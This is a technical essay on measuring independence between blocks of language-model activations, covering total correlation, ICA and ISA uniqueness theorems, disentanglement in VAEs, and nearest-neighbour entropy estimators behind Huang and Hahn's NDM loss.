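The argument so far assumes that the activations have a density, but strictly speaking, a language model's activations don't. The vocabulary and the maximum text length are finite, so the model can receive only finitely many texts and produce only finitely many activations. Total correlation can still be defined by using the ordinary entropy H in place of h, but it becomes almost useless as an objective.

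Consider any two different activations. A block merges them only if their difference has no component at all in that block. For a randomly chosen rotation the probability of this is zero, and there are only finitely many pairs to consider. Almost every rotation therefore keeps all the activations distinct in every block. Each block then has the full entropy H of the activation, and so does the whole vector, which gives

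TC = S × H − H = (S − 1)H.

This is the largest value possible, and nearly all rotations share it.

Suppose two fair bits place a point at one of the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1). On these axes, each coordinate has 1 bit of entropy and the total correlation is 0. After a one-degree rotation, each coordinate takes four different values and so reveals both bits. The total correlation jumps to 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits and stays there until 45 degrees, where two corners share a value on each axis and it drops to 1 bit. The correct rotation is still the minimum, but total correlation is constant at the angles around it, so a search has no direction to follow.

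Language models come close to this extreme case. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about architecture and training, different texts give different activations at the last token with probability one. In billions of comparisons on six language models, no two texts gave the same activation. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the activations at all its positions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) gives a version of the theorem for each layer.

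The joint entropy H is the entropy of the whole text up to the current token. Almost any block of a rotated activation, read with unlimited precision, identifies that text, so the block's entropy is also H. In a sample of a million distinct activations, H is about 20 bits, so 12 blocks would have a total correlation of 11H, or about 219 bits, under almost every rotation.

Activations can also lack a density when they vary continuously. If every activation has length 1, as in *ICA Lens*, the length of one block determines the combined length of the others. Where those lengths vary continuously, the blocks have infinite mutual information. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) explains that the usual formula fails when one variable is a function of another. The general definition divides both ranges into finitely many cells and takes the largest mutual information over all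 such divisions, which here has no upper limit. *ICA Lens* avoids this problem because it maximizes how non-Gaussian each coordinate is and never computes total correlation.

### An earlier dispute over the same problem

Researchers met this problem earlier, when they tried to measure how much information a network's layers keep about its input. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that this information first rises during training and then falls, and proposed that the fall helps explain why networks generalize. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that in a deterministic network with common smooth activation functions, the true value cannot fall, because whatever the weights, it is infinite for continuous inputs and almost always equal to the input's entropy for discrete ones.

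The reported changes came from *binning*, which rounds each neuron's output to one of a few intervals. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network had 4,096 possible inputs, and as the bins shrank, the estimate approached ln 4096 ≈ 8.3 nats at every stage of training. Larger bins gave curves that rose and fell. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that these curves tracked how tightly the activations cluster, which is a real property of the network but depends on bin size.

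Later work supports the warning about bins. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, found that results supported or contradicted the 2017 hypothesis depending on the binning method. They then trained networks that use only a limited set of values throughout, so that they could compute the information exactly. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes the opposite failure, in which most of the data falls into one bin because the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, and the estimate drops to almost zero.

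### Choosing a resolution

Total correlation becomes informative again if you ignore differences below some scale, for example by adding Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction, as Goldfeld and colleagues did. The noisy vector X + Z has a density even if X takes only finitely many values, because the noise spreads each value into a Gaussian. Rotating the noise does not change its distribution, so R(X + Z) has the same distribution as RX + Z. The joint entropy of RX + Z is therefore the same for every rotation R, and the reduction to a sum of block entropies holds exactly.

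Rotating the data can still change the joint entropy of the binned values, because the bins stay aligned with the axes.

In the example with four corners, a rotation of one degree splits each of a coordinate's two values into a pair about 0.035 apart. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, the pairs remain distinct and the total correlation is still about 2 bits. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the pairs blur together and the total correlation is only about 0.04 bits. At this larger noise level, the objective rises gradually with the angle, so a search can follow it down to the minimum.

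The noise has to be continuous. In *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) studied dropout, which multiplies neurons' outputs by random factors during training. They proved that if the factors only switch neurons fully on or off, the outputs still carry infinite information about a continuous input, unless the switching destroys that information altogether. Drawing the factors from a continuous distribution makes the information finite under mild conditions.

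Choosing how much noise to add requires judging which differences matter to the network. Goldfeld and colleagues trained image classifiers with noise in the hidden layers and counted errors on handwritten digits. The network without noise made 50 errors on average. Noise of 0.05 and 0.1 gave 50 and 51 errors, 0.2 gave 86, and 0.5 gave about 2,200. The classifier evidently did not need detail finer than about 0.1. Von Strauss's tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models give a rough idea for language models. Rounding activations to 8 bits produced no collisions between texts, and rounding to 4 bits produced only a few, so most texts still have distinct activation vectors even after coarse rounding.

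A nearest-neighbour method cannot detect structure much finer than the distance between neighbouring points, so a larger sample gives it a finer resolution. Huang and Hahn's best setting for GPT-2 Small searched about 410,000 activations for each neighbour. With unlimited data from a finite set of texts, the neighbours would eventually be exact repeats.

At a fixed resolution, rescaling a block can also change the total correlation. Stretching a block tenfold before adding the noise reveals details that the noise would have hidden, so the total correlation can rise. Whitening stretches low-variance directions in the same way. With the same noise added after whitening, a low-variance direction counts as much as a high-variance one, whereas in the original space the noise might hide it completely. Two searches that differ only in whether they whiten can therefore select different blocks, even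 when the network's variables lie in orthogonal subspaces.

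## When independence picks out one meaningful answer

A search over rotations always returns the rotation with the lowest score it found, even when the resulting blocks mean nothing. The blocks can be interpreted only if the minimum is unique, the network keeps its variables in separate subspaces, and those variables are roughly independent in the text that the activations come from.

### Why Gaussian data give no answer

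The simplest case with no unique answer is whitened Gaussian data, whose total correlation is zero at every rotation angle. The density at x is proportional to exp(−|x|²/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the data doesn't change it.

In two dimensions, a short calculation shows why non-Gaussian data behave differently. Suppose two independent sources s₁ and s₂ have smooth, positive densities, and let g₁ and g₂ be the logarithms of those densities. The log density of the pair is then g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂). Rotate the pair by an angle t to get new coordinates y₁ and y₂. If these are independent too, the log density must also be a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so differentiating it once by y₁ and once by y₂ must give zero everywhere. That derivative is

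sin t cos t × (g₂″(s₂) − g₁″(s₁)).

Unless t is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps or flips the axes, the difference in brackets must be zero. Since s₁ and s₂ vary separately, both second derivatives must equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, so the density is Gaussian. The axes are therefore ambiguous only if both sources are Gaussian, and one non-Gaussian source is enough to identify them.

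Comon's 1994 theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. If at most one source is Gaussian, any linear map that keeps the coordinates independent can only reorder and rescale them. Comon's proof relies on the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem: if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Theis (2004), in *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited*, gives a simpler proof using second derivatives of the log density, as in the calculation above.

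Without whitening, unequal variances can still identify the axes of Gaussian data, as they did for the Gaussian with variances 4 and 1. But they don't determine how to group the axes into blocks. There are three ways to pair up four Gaussian coordinates with different variances, and total correlation is zero for all of them.

### Blocks that cannot be split further

Four independent non-Gaussian sources have the same grouping problem, because with block sizes [2, 2], any pairing of them gives independent blocks. To remove this ambiguity, ISA theory requires each block to be *irreducible*, meaning that no invertible linear transformation splits it into independent parts. *Independent subspace analysis is unique given irreducibility* (2007) identifies this as the key condition for a unique answer.

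Earlier, Theis (2004), in *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis*, had used a multivariate Darmois–Skitovitch theorem to prove uniqueness for independent groups of sources. Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, then dropped the requirement that all groups have the same size. Any random vector with finite covariance has a decomposition into independent, irreducible blocks. The decomposition is unique except for three freedoms:

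- Blocks of the same size can change places.
- Any invertible transformation can act inside a block.
- If there are several independent Gaussian components, only the subspace they span together is unique.

In *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, Gutch and Theis (2012) conclude that the data also determine the block sizes. The theorems cover all invertible linear maps, so they apply to a search over rotations if the true blocks are orthogonal or the researcher whitens the data first.

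Independence may not pick out one answer if the search uses the wrong block sizes. Suppose a point is uniformly distributed over a disc of radius 1. Its two coordinates are dependent, because a large value of one limits the other. Since the disc looks the same from every angle, splitting it into two one-dimensional blocks gives a total correlation of ln π − 1, or about 0.145 nats, however the axes are rotated. The choice of axes is therefore arbitrary. Theis warns more generally that a decomposition that is only "as independent as possible" depends on the measure and the algorithm.

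In a simulation, Theis mixed an irreducible two-dimensional source with a one-dimensional one and ran three ICA algorithms 100 times. None ever recovered the original mixing matrix, but two, JADE and Extended Infomax, found the right subspaces once their output coordinates were in the right order.

Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, prove that this must happen for some sources. Their condition concerns the coordinates u₁, …, u_k of a source. For any weights wᵢ whose squares add up to 1, it requires

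h(w₁u₁ + … + w_ku_k) ≥ w₁²h(u₁) + … + w_k²h(u_k).

The entropy along any direction in the block must be at least this weighted average of the coordinate entropies. If it is, mixing coordinates from different blocks cannot lower the sum of coordinate entropies, so regrouping the best ICA solution gives an ISA solution. The disc meets the condition because all its directions have the same entropy. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz say in *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* that the full class of sources for which the theorem holds is an open question.

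If every part of a real activation depends at least slightly on every other part, the whole vector is irreducible, and the only exact solution is a single block. The uniqueness theorems don't cover the best approximate solution.

How clearly an approximate minimum stands out depends partly on how far the blocks are from Gaussian. Suppose whitened data have exactly independent blocks. By Cardoso's formula, the total correlation at a wrong rotation equals the non-Gaussianity that the blocks lose through mixing, so it can't exceed the non-Gaussianity they started with. Each coordinate of the uniform square has 0.176 nats of non-Gaussianity, so the limit is 0.353 nats, and a 45-degree rotation comes close at 0.307. If the blocks are nearly Gaussian, total correlation barely changes with rotation, and a little extra dependence or sampling error can move the minimum a long way.

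### Total correlation as a training penalty

Researchers who trained networks to produce independent codes found a more severe form of non-uniqueness. A *variational autoencoder* compresses each input x, such as an image, into a short code z, then reconstructs the input from it. Its encoder gives a distribution q(z|x) over codes, and training penalizes the divergence of q(z|x) from a fixed distribution p(z) with independent coordinates. Researchers hoped for disentanglement, where each coordinate represents one factor of variation, such as an object's size or position. A variant called β-VAE increases the weight of the penalty, which improves disentanglement but worsens the reconstructions.

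Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain this trade-off by splitting the average penalty into two parts:

I(x; z) + D(q(z)‖p(z)),

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. The second part encourages independent coordinates. The first is the information that the code holds about the input, and penalizing it harms reconstruction. Kim and Mnih therefore left the original penalty at its normal weight and added a separate one for the total correlation of the code's coordinates.

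*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) estimated the total correlation of a VAE's codes by training a second network to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. Shuffling each coordinate separately across a batch keeps the marginals the same but makes the coordinates nearly independent. If the second network gives probability D(z) that a code is real, the average of log(D(z)/(1 − D(z))) over real codes approximates the total correlation. Penalizing this estimate during training gave better disentanglement than β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) proposed an equivalent penalty that needs no second network, and reported a strong relation between total correlation and disentanglement in models trained with it.

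Kim and Mnih point out that low total correlation doesn't guarantee a meaningful code. If the encoder ignores its input and always draws codes from the prior p(z), total correlation is zero but the code contains no information about the input. A rotation can't fail this way because it is reversible.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any code with independent, continuously distributed coordinates, infinitely many reversible transformations mix all the coordinates but leave the code's distribution exactly the same. If one such code matches the true factors, its transformed versions fit the data equally well and also have a total correlation of zero, so we cannot tell from the data alone which code is right.

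Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, note that the proof combines rotations with transformations of each coordinate's distribution. For two independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, it works like this:

1. Convert each number to the value at the same percentile of a standard Gaussian, which gives two independent Gaussians.
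2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which keeps them independent.
3. Convert each result back to its percentile, which gives two independent uniform numbers again.

This takes the code (0.5, 0.9) to about (0.82, 0.82). Changing only the first number, from 0.5 to 0.9, moves the result to about (0.97, 0.50), so both new coordinates change.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of codes sampled from the encoder but raised that of the encoder's mean codes, which researchers normally use as the representation. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The researchers could not reliably identify the good models from any score computed without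 labels, including total correlation.

### Why a search over rotations can escape

The theorem means that an unsupervised method needs assumptions about both the model and the data. It does not rule out success on data with suitable structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally converge on the right solution.

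A search for independent blocks assumes linearity, but steps 1 and 3 above are non-linear. Without them the trick fails, because rotating a uniform distribution on a square by 45 degrees makes its coordinates dependent. Locatello and colleagues contrast their result with linear ICA, where the sources are identifiable.

Linearity helps only if the blocks are also non-Gaussian. If the code is already Gaussian with equal variances, step 2 alone mixes the coordinates but leaves them independent.

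Orthogonality makes whitening unnecessary, but only if the network's own blocks are orthogonal. There is some evidence that orthogonality is useful. Across six data sets and six models, Geyer and colleagues found that the orthogonality of the factors' subspaces predicted performance on later tasks better than standard disentanglement scores, which require each factor to have its own coordinate. A code rotated by 45 degrees can fail completely on those scores even though its factors remain orthogonal.

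The linearity assumption could be wrong for some networks. Huang and Hahn acknowledge this limitation and cite recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. If a network encodes two variables non-linearly in the same dimensions, the variables may not have separate linear subspaces.

### Exclusive features in a toy network

The uniqueness theorems leave open whether a network has independent blocks at all. Huang and Hahn expect each group of exclusive features to have its own block, and the equations of their toy network show why. The network compresses a vector x of feature strengths into h = Wx and reconstructs it as

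x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If only feature i is active, the output for another feature j is ReLU(xᵢ wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ), where wᵢ and wⱼ are the features' directions. A slightly negative bias bⱼ can remove this false signal if the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ is small. If both features are active, the false signal adds to the true value of feature j, and ReLU can't separate the two. Overlap is therefore most harmful between features that occur together. Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusiveness may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity, the rarity of each feature.

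In the experiment with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, each group had no active feature a quarter of the time and otherwise had exactly one, with a strength between 0 and 1. The trained network left 5.9% of the variance unexplained, with zero overlap between the groups. Because the groups were independent by design, splitting the space between them gives zero total correlation.

The blocks are also irreducible. Within a block, every activation lies on one of 20 line segments that start at the origin, one for each feature. If the block had two independent parts, each would vary along its own segment, and their combinations would fill a two-dimensional area, which a set of line segments does not contain. A search for irreducible blocks should therefore keep a group of exclusive features together.

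The argument requires the strengths to vary. If a variable has four equally common values that the network stores at the corners of a square, the coordinates along its two sides are independent bits. A search with one-dimensional blocks could then split the variable, even though its values are mutually exclusive.

The groups began to overlap when each was silent 75% of the time. Both were then active in only 6% of samples, compared with 56% when each was silent 25% of the time. The overlap did little harm to reconstruction, with only 3.5% of the variance unexplained, but it prevented any rotation from separating the groups completely.

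Too few dimensions can have a similar effect. Huang and Hahn trained networks on four groups, of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features:

| Dimensions | Variance unexplained | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.6% | The two groups of 15 overlap |
| 12 | 6.6% | The four groups are largely orthogonal |
| 16 | 1.6% | Some features within a group are also orthogonal |

Huang and Hahn attribute the overlap at 10 dimensions to each feature in the larger groups occurring less often. If two groups span the same dimensions, no linear map can isolate either one, so the best possible partition puts both in one block. Larger toy networks, with up to 400 features in 64 dimensions, again showed clear orthogonal structure, and NDM recovered partitions close to the true ones from activations alone.

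Features that co-occur sometimes get similar directions rather than being pushed apart. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) generated features whose probabilities depend on a hidden position along a curve, so features with similar positions tend to be active together. In two or three dimensions, ReLU networks arranged these features much as linear networks did. A linear network with so few dimensions keeps the directions of greatest variance, so features that rise and fall together get similar directions. Interference between them then carries useful information, because one active feature makes its neighbours more likely to be active. With more dimensions, such as eight, the ReLU networks used a different arrangement with sparse interference. Huang and Hahn's argument therefore applies best to groups that are independent of each other, as theirs were.

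### Irreducible features in language models

Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, also define features by dependence. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it cannot be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. Their best-known examples are circles in language models' activations that represent days of the week and months of the year. Huang and Hahn suggest that each of their feature groups can count as one such feature, because its members depend on each other and not on other groups.

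However, the two definitions treat mutually exclusive features differently. Suppose two features never occur together and lie on perpendicular axes. Engels and colleagues would split them because they don't co-occur. Total correlation favors keeping them in one block because they are dependent (if one is active, the other is not). A researcher would want this grouping for the values of a variable such as the previous token. But the same objective would also group two unrelated features that happen never to appear in the same context.

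No one knows how much of a language model consists of such multi-dimensional features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, some concepts occupy several dimensions, but the evidence does not establish how common this is.

### Factored representations in transformers

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from transformers trained to predict the next token. Five hidden processes running in parallel generated the sequences. Each token was a single number that encoded the outputs of all five, and the network was given no information that the tokens had parts.

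To predict well, a network must track how likely each hidden state is. Each process had a three-dimensional state, and tracking it takes two dimensions because probabilities add up to 1. Tracking the five processes separately therefore takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. In a trained transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance, whereas the combined representation would have needed 135. Each process had its own nearly orthogonal subspace. A network with 480 dimensions, enough for the full combined representation, gave similar results.

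These subspaces represent continuously varying beliefs, with similar beliefs in similar directions, rather than exclusive features. Orthogonal blocks can therefore arise without the structure that Huang and Hahn assume, which strengthens the case for an objective defined by independence alone.

In another experiment, Shai and colleagues made each process depend on the ones before it in a chain. The network still represented the processes separately, even though their states were correlated. Their theory explains this by conditional independence. Once the tokens are known, the network can update its beliefs about each process separately without losing information. Total correlation instead measures how dependent the blocks are across the whole data set. In the chain, the network's subspaces share information, so their total correlation is above zero, and a search might find a different partition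 with a lower value.

The network also separated the processes when doing so made its predictions worse. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate beliefs were no longer enough for the best prediction. At every noise level, the network first settled into about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. It stayed close to that arrangement when noise was low and gradually used more dimensions when noise was high. Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that larger models do the same, but they tested only small networks trained on artificial data.

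### Correlated and hierarchical concepts

People often want to separate concepts that are not independent. A city's country almost always determines its continent, so separate blocks for the two would share nearly all the information about the continent, which is 2 bits if there are four equally common continents. A search that minimizes total correlation can avoid this by putting both concepts in one block. RAVEL is a data set for testing whether methods can separate attributes such as these. Huang and Hahn did not use it in its intended way because they expected models to store such attributes together, and expected NDM to merge them even if the models did not. A researcher who wants to change a city's country in the model without changing its continent would need a supervised method.

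Independence can also favor an arbitrary split. Suppose each of the four continents has eight equally common countries. Identifying a country then takes 5 bits, which can be divided into 2 bits for the continent and 3 bits for the country's position on a list of that continent's countries. The two parts are independent, so a search for irreducible blocks would separate them if the network's geometry allowed it. But the second block would have the same value for the third country on every list, even though those countries have nothing useful in common.

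Some hierarchical concepts apply only to part of the data. A block for dog breeds would be inactive whenever the text is not about dogs, so it would share information with a block for the topic. If 1% of tokens concern dogs, the two blocks share about 0.08 bits for this reason alone. If half of them do, the blocks share 1 bit. A rare subcategory can therefore have its own block while sharing little information with its parent's block, but a common one is more likely to end up in the same block as its parent category.

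Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentanglement excludes correlated and hierarchical factors and suits artificial data better than most realistic data sets. Blocks are less restrictive because they allow any dependence inside them. But if most of a model's concepts are linked, the blocks have to be large, which makes them harder to interpret.

### The choice of text

The same network can have different independent blocks on different text. Suppose a corpus is half French and half English, and half legal and half medical. If 90% of the French texts are legal and 90% of the English texts are medical, language and subject have about 0.53 bits of mutual information. If every combination is equally common, they have none. The objective therefore favors putting language and subject in the same block on the first corpus, but not on the second.

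Huang and Hahn found that partitions of GPT-2 Small's activations scored higher when the activations came from MiniPile, a small and varied collection of text, than when they came from OpenWebText, which resembles the model's training data. They scored each partition by how concentrated the effect of changing one piece of information was in a few blocks, from 0 (spread evenly) to nearly 1 (all in one block). MiniPile scored higher in all six settings they compared, with 0.71 against 0.61 in the best one. OpenWebText lowered the scores on four of the five tests, but not on the test for the previous token.

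They suggest that MiniPile did better because it is more diverse. That would make sense if varied text breaks up accidental correlations between topics, styles and sentence patterns, but they did not test this explanation. A researcher could also balance a corpus deliberately, for example by adding French medical texts, but would have to know in advance that language and subject are separate variables. An unsupervised search is supposed to work without that kind of knowledge.

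## Estimating the entropies from samples

A search over rotations compares sums of block entropies, which must be estimated from a sample of activations because their density is unknown. Estimating the density by dividing the space into cells and counting the points in each works poorly in high dimensions. Halving every axis of a 32-dimensional block already gives about 4.3 billion cells, nearly all of them empty. Nearest-neighbour distances avoid this problem. A point's nearest neighbour is closer where the data are denser, and entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the density, so short neighbour distances indicate low entropy.

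### From neighbour distance to entropy

Kozachenko and Leonenko turned this observation into an estimator in 1987. For N points in a d-dimensional block, εᵢ is the distance from point xᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour. The ball of radius εᵢ around xᵢ contains an unknown share Pᵢ of the total probability.

The average of ln Pᵢ turns out not to depend on the density. For each of the other N − 1 points, consider the ball around xᵢ that just reaches it. The probability inside that ball is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because a random point has a 10% chance of landing in a ball that holds 10% of the probability, and likewise for any other percentage. Pᵢ is therefore the k-th smallest of N − 1 independent uniform numbers, which has the density

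k × C(N−1, k) × P^(k−1) × (1−P)^(N−k−1),

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from N − 1. Averaging ln P over this density gives

E[ln Pᵢ] = ψ(k) − ψ(N).

Here ψ is the digamma function, which satisfies ψ(1) ≈ −0.577 and ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n, and is close to ln n for large n.

The next step connects the probability in the ball to the density at its centre. If the density is nearly constant across the ball, the probability is the density times the volume:

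Pᵢ ≈ p(xᵢ) × c_d × εᵢᵈ,

where c_d is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. Taking logarithms gives −ln p(xᵢ) ≈ ln c_d + d ln εᵢ − ln Pᵢ. Replacing ln Pᵢ by its average, and then averaging over all the points, gives the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator:

ĥ(X) = ψ(N) − ψ(k) + ln c_d + d × (mean of ln εᵢ).

The factor d comes from the volume of the ball. You can check it by doubling every coordinate, which adds ln 2 to every log distance and d ln 2 to the entropy. The estimate rises by the same amount as the entropy only if the log distances are multiplied by d.

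The only approximation in this derivation is that the density is constant within the ball. In most of the numerical tests in *Estimating Mutual Information*, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, the resulting error shrank about as fast as k/N. A larger k widens the ball, which worsens the approximation but reduces random fluctuations. In *ICA based on a Smooth Estimation of the Differential Entropy*, Faivishevsky and Goldberger tried the estimator on 100 samples from exponential distributions. The mean squared error was 0.029 with k = 1, 0.014 with k = 4 and 0.012 with k = 10.

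The approximation is much less accurate in high dimensions. Suppose 410,000 points, the number Huang and Hahn searched for GPT-2 Small, fill a ball uniformly. The point nearest to the centre is typically 0.13% of the way to the edge in two dimensions and 81% of the way in 64. In 64 dimensions, halving that distance would take 2⁶⁴ times as many points. Real activations may vary in far fewer directions than the block has dimensions, which would bring neighbours closer but make the density even less uniform across the ball.

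### Earlier uses in ICA and ISA

In one dimension you can sort the sample and use the gaps between successive values, which statisticians call spacings. Each gap contains 1/(N + 1) of the probability on average, whatever the density. Treating the density as constant within each gap gives the estimate

ĥ = mean of ln((N + 1)(z₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − z₍ᵢ₎)),

where z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. Learned-Miller and Fisher used a version of this for ICA, in which each spacing spans m gaps, with m about √N, because single gaps vary too much.

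Entropy estimates based on single gaps between neighboring values mislead a search over rotations. A sample of 250 points in the plane contains 31,125 pairs, and the two points in each pair have the same coordinate on one of the axes at some rotation within 90 degrees. At that angle the gap is zero, its logarithm is −∞, and so is the estimated entropy. A search would find thousands of these meaningless minima. Using gaps that span several values reduces the problem, and Learned-Miller and Fisher reduced it further by replacing each point with 30 slightly noisy copies.

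Distances between k-nearest neighbours can be used to estimate the entropy of blocks of several dimensions, where sorting doesn't work. *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances* (Póczos and Lőrincz, 2005) proposed two variants of this approach for ISA and tested both in simulations. The method is close to NDM's objective, which Huang and Hahn applied to language models twenty years later.

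Faivishevsky and Goldberger wanted an estimate that changes smoothly with the rotation, so that a search can follow its gradient. A nearest-neighbour estimate has kinks where one point replaces another as the nearest. They averaged the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimate over every k from 1 to N − 1. The result is a constant plus d times the mean log distance between all pairs of points. Their method matched or beat the best other method on five of nine ICA problems with 1,000 samples each.

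Faivishevsky and Goldberger's formula does not estimate entropy accurately, though they describe it as consistent. As the number of samples from a uniform distribution on an interval of length 1 grows, the estimate tends to ln 2 − ½, or 0.19 nats, but the true entropy is 0. For the largest values of k, the balls cover most of the data, and the density within them is far from constant. Faivishevsky and Goldberger argue that the inaccuracy matters little for optimization, where it is more important that the estimate rises and falls with the true entropy than that it is exact. The same argument is the best defence of NDM's loss, which departs further from the entropy formula.

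### From total correlation to the NDM loss

For fixed block sizes d₁, …, d_S and a fixed sample size, the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimate of the sum of block entropies is a constant plus

d₁ × (mean log distance in block 1) + … + d_S × (mean log distance in block S).

Huang and Hahn instead minimize the plain sum

L = m₁ + … + m_S,

where m_s is the mean distance from a point to its nearest neighbour in block s. The loss therefore has neither the logarithm nor the factor d.

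Huang and Hahn's appendix gives the entropy estimate as a constant plus the mean log neighbour distance, but that mean should be multiplied by d, the block's dimension. The omission can change which rotation is best only when blocks differ in size, because with equal sizes it rescales the sum of mean log distances by the same factor for every rotation. Suppose a rotation shortens the neighbour distances in a 32-dimensional block by 3% and lengthens those in a 128-dimensional block by 1%. The estimated sum of entropies increases by 32 ln 0.97 + 128 ln 1.01 = 0.30 nats, so the rotation has made the blocks more dependent. Without the factor d, the sum of mean log distances falls by 0.02 and the rotation looks like an improvement.

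Plain distances partly compensate, because a larger block usually has longer distances and so contributes more to the loss. In high dimension, distances grow roughly with the square root of d if every coordinate has the same variance. If the mean distances in the two blocks go from 1 and 2 to 0.97 and 2.02, the loss falls from 3 to 2.99, so the change still counts as an improvement. A block's variance also affects its weight in the loss, although variance by itself does not measure dependence.

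**The missing logarithm.** The mean of plain distances corresponds to a different kind of entropy. The *Rényi entropy* of order α is

H_α = (1/(1−α)) × ln ∫ p(x)^α dx,

which approaches ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. Orders below 1 give more weight to sparse regions. Pál, Póczos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs*, proved that one can estimate it from neighbour distances raised to the power d(1−α), provided that the data have a density and stay within a bounded region. They also found errors in several earlier consistency proofs for nearest-neighbour estimators, including the one from 1987.

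A power of 1 gives α = 1 − 1/d. The order is 0.5 for a two-dimensional block, about 0.97 for 32 dimensions and 0.99 for 128. With enough data, the mean distance in a block approaches

m ≈ γ × N^(−1/d) × exp(H_α/d),

where γ depends only on d and k. So NDM's loss adds up exponentials of Rényi entropies per dimension, while total correlation requires the sum of the ordinary entropies.

Pál and colleagues also tested their estimator on ISA, with six three-dimensional sources and 2,000 samples. They chose α = 0.99 to approximate ordinary entropy, which in three dimensions means raising distances to the power 0.03. Using the distances themselves would have given α = 0.67. After a standard ICA algorithm had separated the coordinates, the estimator grouped them correctly into the six sources.

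Even at order 0.97, the Rényi entropy can differ a lot from the ordinary entropy. It is larger by approximately the variance of ln p divided by 2d. For a Gaussian block, this difference is about a quarter of a nat whatever the covariance, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The difference can be much larger if a block mixes tight clusters with scattered points.

For example, suppose that under rotation A half the points in a 32-dimensional block have a neighbour at distance 0.1 and half at distance 1. Under rotation B every point has a neighbour at distance 0.5. The mean distance is 0.55 for A and 0.50 for B, so B scores better under NDM. But 32 times the mean log distance is −36.8 for A and −22.2 for B, so A's estimated entropy is lower by almost 15 nats.

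Rényi entropy also lacks a property that total correlation relies on. The sum of the variables' ordinary entropies is never below their joint entropy, and the two are equal only if the variables are independent. With Rényi entropy, the sum can be lower than the joint value. For example, two events that each have a probability of 2% and happen together 1% of the time are strongly dependent. At order 0.5, their Rényi entropies add up to 0.494 nats, while the joint value is 0.501, so the difference is negative. Independent events would give a difference of zero, so a search that minimizes this difference could prefer the dependent pair.

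**When the loss still works.** A lower loss does at least lower a ceiling on the estimated sum of entropies. The mean of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the mean, so the estimate is at most a constant plus d₁ ln m₁ + … + d_S ln m_S. For a given total L, that expression is largest when each m_s is proportional to d_s. The estimated sum of entropies therefore cannot exceed

d ln L + a constant,

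where d is the full dimension and the constant depends only on the sample size and block sizes. In 768 dimensions, reducing the loss by 1% lowers this ceiling by 7.7 nats. The estimate itself may lie well below the ceiling, so two rotations can still come out in the wrong order.

The loss ranks the two rotations correctly if distances are spread around their mean in a similar way under both, and one rotation has shorter mean distances in every block. If a rotation shortens the mean distances in some blocks and lengthens them in others, the blocks should also have equal sizes and similar mean distances, so that small changes in the loss are nearly proportional to changes in the estimated entropy. NDM starts with blocks of equal size but merges some during training, so the ranking becomes less reliable.

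In Huang and Hahn's toy networks, the loss ranked the partitions correctly. With four feature groups, the mean distance was 0.016 while some blocks still mixed two groups, and 0.004 once the groups had separated. These values come from searching 1,024 activations for each point's nearest neighbour. During training, Huang and Hahn searched only four, including the point itself. They found that searching a small number was crucial but could not explain why. The nearest of three random points is usually too far away to estimate the local density from, so the method's success on these networks cannot depend on accurate entropy estimates.

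Huang and Hahn's other explanation of NDM may fit this case better. Mixing two groups in one block spreads the block's points from a few lines over whole planes, which increases typical distances even with few candidates. They call NDM's link to total correlation only heuristic.

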